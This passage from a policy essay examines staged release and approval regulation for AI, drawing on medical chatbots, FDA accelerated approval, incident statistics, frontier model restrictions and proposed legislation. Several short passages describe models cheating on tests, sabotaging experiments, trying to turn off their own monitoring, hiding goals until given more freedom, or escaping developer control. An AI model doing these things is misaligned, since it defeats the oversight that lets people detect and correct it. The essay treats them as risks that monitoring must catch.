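| Limits | A nurse approves every reply | A nurse reads each conversation the next day | Random checks |
| Main measurement | Dangerous replies, before the nurse corrects them | Late treatment of serious illness | Late treatment |
| Widen if | There are none | There are 15 cases or fewer, where 10 would be normal | |
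| Pause or withdraw if | There are any | There are 16 or more | There are 16 or more in any group of 3,750 patients |

In stage 1, the nurse protects patients by correcting the chatbot's mistakes, so few patients would come to harm even if the chatbot were dangerous. The hospitals therefore have to count the mistakes before the nurse corrects them. The same problem arises whenever the hospitals loosen the limits, because results from a supervised chatbot are only indirect evidence about an unsupervised one.

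### The UK Commission's learner plates

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent commission on healthcare AI in September 2025. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations a year later, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

One recommendation is staged authorization, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. Patients would get new models early, under close supervision and strict safeguards, and a model would receive fuller authorization if it proved safe and effective in real use.

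According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the first users could be healthcare providers that can demonstrate enough "AI readiness". They would apply extra risk controls and gather the evidence for full authorization. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) for March describe a ready provider as having the infrastructure, governance and skills to deploy AI safely. Members disagreed about the merits and feasibility of accrediting such providers, but agreed that early deployment at scale would need better monitoring. They also insisted that manufacturers should still have to show their products are safe and improve patients' outcomes.

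The Commission has a similar idea for AI agents. Its commissioners advised that agents should show what they can do over time before taking on riskier work, much as human professionals do, according to minutes quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*.

The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a device is in use. Its recommendations, quoted in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026), include surveillance in proportion to a device's risks, benefits and uncertainty, and version control for deployed devices. It also recommends more regular performance reports and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, which patients and staff use to report suspected problems. The public would be able to look up incidents involving a particular device. The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers,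 including the power to fine manufacturers that break the rules.

Without version control, nobody can tell whether a run of incidents began with an update. Updates also weaken the comparison with learner drivers, because a developer may replace a model before it has finished its first stage, whereas a learner who passes the test is still the same driver the next day. If 500 patients a month used the symptom chatbot, stage 2 would take seven and a half months, about twice as long as a model generation in CGD's figures. The hospitals would have to freeze the model or decide in advance which results carry over to the new version. Learners also face a published pass mark, but the MHRA's announcement gives none for models.

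Starting provisional release at the best-prepared hospitals is sensible for patients, but the evidence then applies less well to other hospitals. Good results there may be roughly the best a short-staffed hospital could hope for.

### Reactions and the government's response

Health bodies mostly welcomed the report. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, was particularly pleased that it supported monitoring devices once they are in use. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation and sat on the Commission, thinks the plans' success depends on whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to carry them out. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, similarly argues that monitoring medical AI after authorization could benefit patients in the UK, the EU and the US, but only if someone enforces it and pays for it.

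HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) also welcomed the report. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, is looking into tools that listen to consultations and write the notes, because their use is growing faster than the understanding of their safety. Learner plates might not apply to some of these tools. HTN notes that products that only transcribe, summarize or draft letters for a clinician to check don't count as medical devices under current rules.

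In *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Health Research Authority asks for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Staged authorization would have to solve this problem, because a hospital that uses a model on patients partly to find out whether it is safe is doing something very close to research, which would normally need ethical review.

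The other problem is the quality of the supervision. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a "human in the loop" can be nominally responsible for a decision the AI system has in practice already made. The hospitals could check for this by adding known mistakes to the replies the nurse reviews and counting how many the nurse catches. If the nurse catches half, stage 1 is much less safe than it looks.

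The government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on October 6, but on staged authorisation it committed only to "exploring new staged authorisation pathways" (MHRA, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a timetable for all the recommendations by spring 2027.

It also opened a third phase of AI Airlock, focused on monitoring, in which developers and regulators try out ways of regulating real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* had concluded that controlled testing alone doesn't adequately reproduce performance in real use. That is a good argument for learner plates, which are still a proposal.

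### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA has had a form of provisional release for drugs since 1992, when it introduced accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumor size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory studies, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those studies don't confirm the benefit.

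The case for this arrangement is that people with a fatal illness may die waiting for a longer trial. The leukemia drug imatinib reached patients this way in 2001, and later evidence confirmed that it worked.

Confirmatory trials have been the weak part of accelerated approval. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general counted 278 drug applications with accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials more than five years late.

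*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Only 20 (43%) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, in some cases based on another surrogate measure, such as the time before the cancer got worse. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

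A drug can stay on the market for years after a trial clearly fails to show a benefit. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug the next year, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

Since Congress changed the rules in December 2022, the FDA may require a confirmatory study to be under way before it approves the drug, and it must set the study's conditions by the time of approval. Companies report the study's progress every 180 days, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

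Starting the study early matters because patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. Programmers in METR's study held back some tasks for a similar reason.

Delay would do more damage with AI than with drugs. The Makena trial's results came eight years after approval but still applied to the drug being sold, whereas a chatbot would have changed too much by then for the results to apply. An AI version of accelerated approval should therefore let permission lapse on a fixed date unless the confirming evidence has arrived. The FDA had to argue for Makena's withdrawal while sales continued. Automatic expiry would give the company a reason to produce the evidence quickly.

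### How many incidents it takes to notice a doubled risk

The threshold of 16 late treatments in stage 2 comes from a short calculation. Suppose years of hospital records show that one patient in 375 normally gets late treatment. Among 3,750 patients, the hospitals should expect λ = 10 cases. If cases are rare and independent, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

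If 10 cases are normal and the hospitals raise an alarm at 16 or more, this formula gives a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. If the chatbot doubles the risk, so that λ = 20, the hospitals have an 84% chance of catching it. As a rule of thumb, monitors need to watch for long enough to expect ten incidents at the old rate.

This method needs far fewer patients than a trial. A trial has to measure both rates, so it needs about 70 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, which is why the earlier estimate for the chatbot was 17,500 patients. But the method works only if the hospitals know the old rate precisely. The eight cases in the original trial's usual-care group wouldn't be enough to establish it, since the true expected number could plausibly have been anything from 3.5 to 16.

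The hospitals must also look for late treatments as thoroughly as they did before they introduced the chatbot. If staff used to notice half of all late treatments and now notice every one because they are watching the chatbot closely, a harmless chatbot will appear to have doubled the risk.

The next table applies the rule of thumb to a restricted release with 50,000 uses a day and a general release with 100 million. Both figures are invented.

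| Normal rate of harm | Uses needed | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5 hours | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 20 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 5.5 years | 1 day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 billion | About 550 years | 100 days |

The times assume that every harm is noticed immediately, which is rarely true. A wrong dose may take days to make someone ill, and a student's loss of skill may not show until the next exam.

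The general release looks far more informative only because it exposes far more people. In every row, if the risk has doubled, monitors should expect about 20 incidents by the time they have enough data, ten of them caused by the new version. A small first stage limits the damage from common problems but provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Restricted releases of frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to secure their own software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

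Two months of use by friendly experts can show whether a model finds real flaws, how many false alarms it raises, and whether it oversteps its instructions. It reveals much less about misuse, because the selected organizations had no wish to attack anyone. Even the benefit was hard for outsiders to establish. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

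The restriction was also meant to give defenders a head start. That can justify a stage even if nobody learns anything from it, but in that case the stage shouldn't count as evidence that a general release is safe.

Google's restricted period was shorter. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on October 28. Three weeks later, Google put Gemini 4 Neon into its public app. At 50,000 uses a day, three weeks would be just long enough to notice that a harm had doubled from its normal rate of one in 100,000 uses. Google would have needed bridging evidence to apply any such finding about Carbon to Neon.

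Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for internal capabilities research. The concern is that a model could help build its successors before anyone notices a problem with it.

A fourteen-day wait includes ten working days, half the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most model evaluations. With 50,000 monitored sessions a day, Anthropic could notice a doubling in any misbehavior that normally occurs at least once in 70,000 sessions. It could plausibly detect a model that habitually cheats on tests or ignores instructions, but probably not one that sabotages one important experiment a year. The wait is still worthwhile because it has little downside and could catch common problems, but its value depends on whether a bad result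 would lead to a longer wait.

### Harms that monitoring catches too late

Monitoring works well when a harm is frequent enough to count, visible soon after it happens, and reversible. If an update makes the imaginary AI tutor reveal answers too early, the district can quickly notice, switch back to the old version and give the students extra practice. Most complaints about chatbots are probably about harms like this. For these, a quick release with good monitoring may be safer than a long wait for a trial of a version that is no longer in use.

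Counting incidents during a provisional release doesn't protect anyone against a first catastrophe. A rule that needs 16 incidents is useless when one is unacceptable, and a clean record from a small stage sets only a loose upper bound on the risk. Developers can instead monitor warning signs that occur more often, such as dangerous requests that get past a filter or attempts by a model to turn off its own monitoring. For severe risks, this is the best use of a restricted stage. But warning signs are surrogates for the harm itself, and some routes to catastrophe may not produce any.

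Deliberate harm is even harder to detect during a provisional release, because the people who intend it can wait. Someone planning an attack has no reason to try it during a closely monitored release to 50 companies when the same model may be open to everyone in two months. A model with hidden goals might also behave well until its developer gave it more freedom. In both cases, the early stages would look safe, and the harm would begin after the developer had relaxed the limits.

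Provisional release also requires that the model can be withdrawn. A developer can shut off a hosted model in minutes, but a hospital that has cut its triage staff may not be able to manage without it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them, because anyone may have a copy.

A developer could offer an open-weight model as a hosted service before releasing the weights. But that stage would test the model only with its filters on and before anyone else had trained it further. The developer would also need to test it without filters, and after skilled people have retrained it to be as dangerous as they can make it. Those tests have to be good enough before the weights are released, because the developer can't take them back if later results are bad.

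## How much evidence a decision needs and who judges it

A school district that can switch its AI tutor back to an older version tomorrow needs less evidence than a developer that is about to publish a model's weights. The size of the difference depends on how much each would gain from a good release and lose from a bad one.

### A threshold for release

Let p be the probability that a release is safe, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Holding the model back brings neither. On average, releasing it is worth pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

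p > L / (B + L)

Suppose the district is considering version 4 of the imaginary tutor. If version 4 is good, 60 more students will pass this year. If it is bad, 120 fewer will. The threshold is 120/180, so the district should be at least 67% sure that version 4 is good. But if the district would notice a problem and switch back after one month of a ten-month school year, only 12 fewer students would pass with a bad version. The threshold would then drop to 12/72, or 17%, so weak evidence would be enough.

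Suppose a frontier model would bring $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and help someone cause a $10 trillion pandemic if it isn't. The developer should hold the model back unless the probability that it is safe is above about 99.9%. GRADE can't settle such a case, because its top level doesn't distinguish a 99% probability of safety from 99.9%.

The benefit B should include only what the new version adds. If customers could get 90% of the benefit from the previous model, B falls to $1 billion and the tolerable chance of disaster falls to one in 10,000. A developer that releases a slightly better model every few weeks therefore adds little benefit with each release to justify any new risk of catastrophe.

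### What waiting is worth

The developer can also test the model for longer and decide later. Suppose a model stays current for four months. It would bring in $40 million over that time if it is safe and lose $100 million soon after release if it isn't, and the developer is 80% sure that it is safe. That is above the 71% threshold, so releasing it is better than never releasing it. Testing first might be even better if the test shows whether the model is safe, but each month of testing would cost the developer $10 million of the possible $40 million.

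| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release now | $12 million |
| Test for one month, then release if safe | $24 million |
| Test for two months, then release if safe | $16 million |
| Test for three months, then release if safe | $8 million |
| Test for four months or more | Nothing |

The developer should wait for a perfect test if it takes less than two and a half months. Real tests are imperfect, so their limit is shorter.

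An 11-month trial can inform only later decisions, because this model will be obsolete before the trial ends. If the result applied fully to later models, the trial would be worth up to $20 million for each later release, since the developer would know from the start whether that model was safe. If the next model differs in ways that matter, the trial may be worth almost nothing. Such a trial should usually run alongside a release that other evidence already justifies.

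When p is below the threshold, the developer shouldn't release the model yet anyway, so the only cost of waiting for evidence is the price of the test. If someone then objects that the trial would take too long, that is a reason to look for a faster test, not to release the model.

### Error rates that depend on the disease

Drug regulators face a similar trade-off when they decide how strong a trial result must be. A false positive puts an ineffective drug on the market, where patients suffer its side effects without benefit, while a false negative keeps an effective drug from people who need it. By convention, regulators allow a 2.5% chance of a false positive when a drug doesn't work, whether the condition it targets is mild or fatal.

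In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the false-positive rate that would minimize expected harm. They estimated the harm of a false negative from the burden of each disease and the harm of a false positive from the side effects of treatment, then looked for the best combination of trial size and significance threshold. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best false-positive rate was roughly 25%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was a little over 1%, stricter than the conventional threshold.

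Patients with pancreatic cancer lose more by waiting for a drug than patients with milder diseases do, and a useless drug adds less to their suffering, which can justify accepting less evidence. A symptom chatbot might similarly need less evidence in a district with no doctor than in a city with several hospitals, provided its bad advice isn't worse than no advice.

In trials of dangerous assistance, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. The Active Site trial would probably have missed even a near-doubling of novices' success, though its combined analysis found it likely that AI helped. By the usual convention, the trial's result is null. Someone applying Isakov and colleagues' reasoning to a weapon might treat the result as a warning and accept that some warnings will be false.

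### Where the formula fails

The formula requires a probability, and nobody has a good estimate of it for the worst harms. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe cases where experts can list what might go wrong but can't assign probabilities, and harder cases where they can't even complete the list. If one reviewer thinks the frontier model is 99% likely to be safe and another thinks 99.99%, the 99.9% threshold lies between them, and no existing data can show who is right. Carpenter and Ezell point out that planning for the worst imaginable outcome doesn't solve this, because people doing that exercise can always come up with something horrific.

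The developer also doesn't bear most of the loss from a disaster. Suppose it would earn $2 billion from the frontier model and is worth $200 billion, which is the most it can lose. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it can accept a one-in-100 chance of disaster, ten times what society should accept. Anthropic describes its policy as aiming for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". That is the right test, but Anthropic still estimates those benefits and costs itself.

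The decision also depends on what rival developers do. Anthropic once committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. According to GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions, chiefly that other developers do the same. Withholding a model prevents little harm if a rival is about to release one that gives the same dangerous help.

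But that argument holds only if the dangers are the same. If two models could each escape their developers' control in their own way, the second release adds almost as much risk as the first. Where the argument holds for one company, it holds for all of them, so they may all release models that none would have released alone. A rule that binds every developer would remove this excuse.

### Acting before the evidence is strong

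Governments have to decide whether to make such rules while the evidence is still weak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

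People who want to wait for more evidence can point to false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of its GPT-2 model and held back the full version for months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Forecasters also expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI in Active Site's trial as actually did, so a law based on that forecast would have rested on an overestimate. Rules are also hard to repeal, and large companies can afford to comply with bad ones more easily than small competitors.

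In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that evidence is valuable, but that requiring too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. This is because companies choose what to disclose, and familiar harms are easier to study than new ones. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent years calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules.

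They have the better argument about rules of that kind. Adopting a rule is a decision with costs and benefits, so the threshold applies to it too. If an incident-reporting rule costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage from a real risk, it is worth having when the risk is more than about 1% likely to be real. Banning a whole class of models costs far more if the fear is mistaken, so it needs much stronger evidence, unless the possible loss is also far larger. The case for waiting is therefore strongest against expensive rules that are hard to undo, and weak against rules that would provide the missing evidence sooner.

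### Who has to prove what

When evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who has to supply the proof. A product whose safety is uncertain stays off the market if the company must prove it safe, but can be sold if the regulator must prove it dangerous.

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which AI models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He seemed to favor putting the burden of proof on developers. The tech industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. President Trump canceled one draft an hour before the signing because it might slow innovation,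 Tech Policy Press reported, although that draft was already voluntary.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, puts the burden on nobody. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not be. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

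The next steps were less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a developer has to show.

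OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day of the order. Under it, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

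In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a government censor between a company and its customers. But disclosure doesn't stop a release, and liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo the harm. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI is late. That seems right for severe risks, where the threshold is so high that missing evidence should count against release.

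Anthropic went further in June, saying in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to "block or deter" models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse of that power. It also called for mandatory independent testing, according to Quartz (2026).

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could then halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft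 bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

| System | Who must show what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | The FDA |
| June 2 order | Nobody has to show anything | Nobody, under the order itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluates the model; the developer publishes its response | Only the developer |
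| Anthropic's June framework | Independent testers assess the model | The government |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The Commerce Department must show an imminent, severe risk | A federal court |

"Imminent" is a much harder test to meet than "significant". A 1% chance that a model will help cause a pandemic within three years is far above any sensible threshold, but a court might not call it imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to the developer, users and the public (B in the formula). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available (L). Commerce would, however, have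 to establish a severe risk before the court reached that stage.

The export controls show why a developer might want a court involved, and the Center for American Progress also wants judicial review. A court could review the government's reasons without first requiring proof of imminent danger. For example, the law could let Commerce briefly suspend a model on reasonable grounds, then require the developer to show a judge that the model was safe enough to return. Forty-five days would be long enough for the 20 business days of evaluation that the EU's Code of Practice suggests, but not for a trial like Active Site's.

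Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called its draft bill a translation of the company's framework that didn't include everything the company wanted. He also said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept.

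Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that sets standards for evaluators. In September, senators were preparing a separate bill on biological and nuclear threats, according to Semafor. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### Whether frontier AI could have its own FDA

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse a product based on the results. The two work better together because the power to refuse gives companies a reason to test carefully, and the test results help the regulator decide sensibly. Drug companies also have a long-term reason to behave well, since most of their profit will come from drugs that still need approval.

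This arrangement depends on conditions that hold for drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI doesn't yet meet them:

| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A molecule | A model that developers and customers can retrain or give new tools |
| Known companies | A manageable number, with compliance staff | A few large laboratories, but many businesses that adapt their models |
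| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience with harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing and development | Registered trials in regulated hospitals | Tests and training inside private companies |
| Enforcement | Prescriptions, insurers and drug police | Developers can work abroad, and anyone can copy published weights |

An unreleased AI model can also be dangerous in ways that an unapproved drug left on a shelf is not. Someone may steal the model, or its developer may use it internally. A regulator that acts only at release would miss both dangers.

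Carpenter and Ezell offer several replies to their own argument. When American drug regulation began in 1906, the government could not block most drugs before sale. Science and a series of crises later made it possible to require review before marketing, in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness, in 1962. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators may be able to detect it. High costs may also keep the number of developers small. Approval works imperfectly even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed.

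Some of the conditions have improved since 2024. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, which is few enough to supervise. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Frequent releases would also give a regulator more leverage, because a company that needs another approval within weeks has a strong reason not to mislead it.

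The lack of good tests is the objection that has held up best. A regulator that can't measure catastrophic risk has to refuse nearly everything or approve nearly everything. That is a reason not to copy the FDA's confidence in large trials, but a regulator could still refuse a model whose developer has no working safeguards, or one that gives clear help with a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell themselves warn that developing AI regulation as slowly as drug regulation may be unsafe, since society might not recover from the crisis that shows which rules are needed.

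### Who assigns the grade

Someone has to judge the evidence before anyone can compare it with a threshold. The candidates are the developer, government testers and private auditors.

| | Access | Independence | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased models | None | Courts can hold it responsible, but it can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Government testers | Models before release, under agreements; classified data | No fee from the developer, but political pressure | People can rarely sue over an official judgment |
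| Private auditors | Whatever the law or contract guarantees | The developer usually pays | Depends on the law and the contract |

Developers know the most and have the strongest reason to grade generously. Their risk reports are still necessary because only they can assemble the evidence, but someone else should assign the final grade.

Government testers can combine a model with classified information about weapons that auditors can't easily get. Khan argues that, because there are so few laboratories, government assessment may be quicker to set up than a new industry of certified auditors, and easier to keep independent. But CAISI needs staff who have worked at the companies it tests, and those staff may want to return. Its agreements with developers are no substitute for a legal right of access. Axios notes that a former Anthropic employee was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director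 after four days. Political pressure could make the agency's grades too lenient or too harsh.

Auditors can share the work of judging evidence, but how rigorously they check depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. Under the leaked bill, evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. They would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks. The fee rule doesn't prevent that, because a developer who dislikes this year's result can hire another auditor next year. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having an independent body select them.

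Buyers should be able to check the evidence too, but contracts may forbid it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a license banning any "test or review" of the AI product it was buying. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Federal agencies have more protection because their procurement rules call for keeping the ability to test what they buy.

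Liability could make all three more careful. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection from responsibility for severe harm, but Khan notes that it doesn't say what standard of care a developer must meet, or whether passing an audit would be a defense. If passing were a complete defense, developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. It would be safer to let courts treat a good audit as some evidence of care, and to make auditors liable for reckless or dishonest grades.

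Illinois will provide the first test of mandatory audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. At the pace in CGD's figures, at least three generations of models would appear between audits, so an annual auditor can't grade each model before release. The auditor could instead pick several releases from the past year and check whether the developer had the required evidence on each release date, and whether any of that evidence had already expired.
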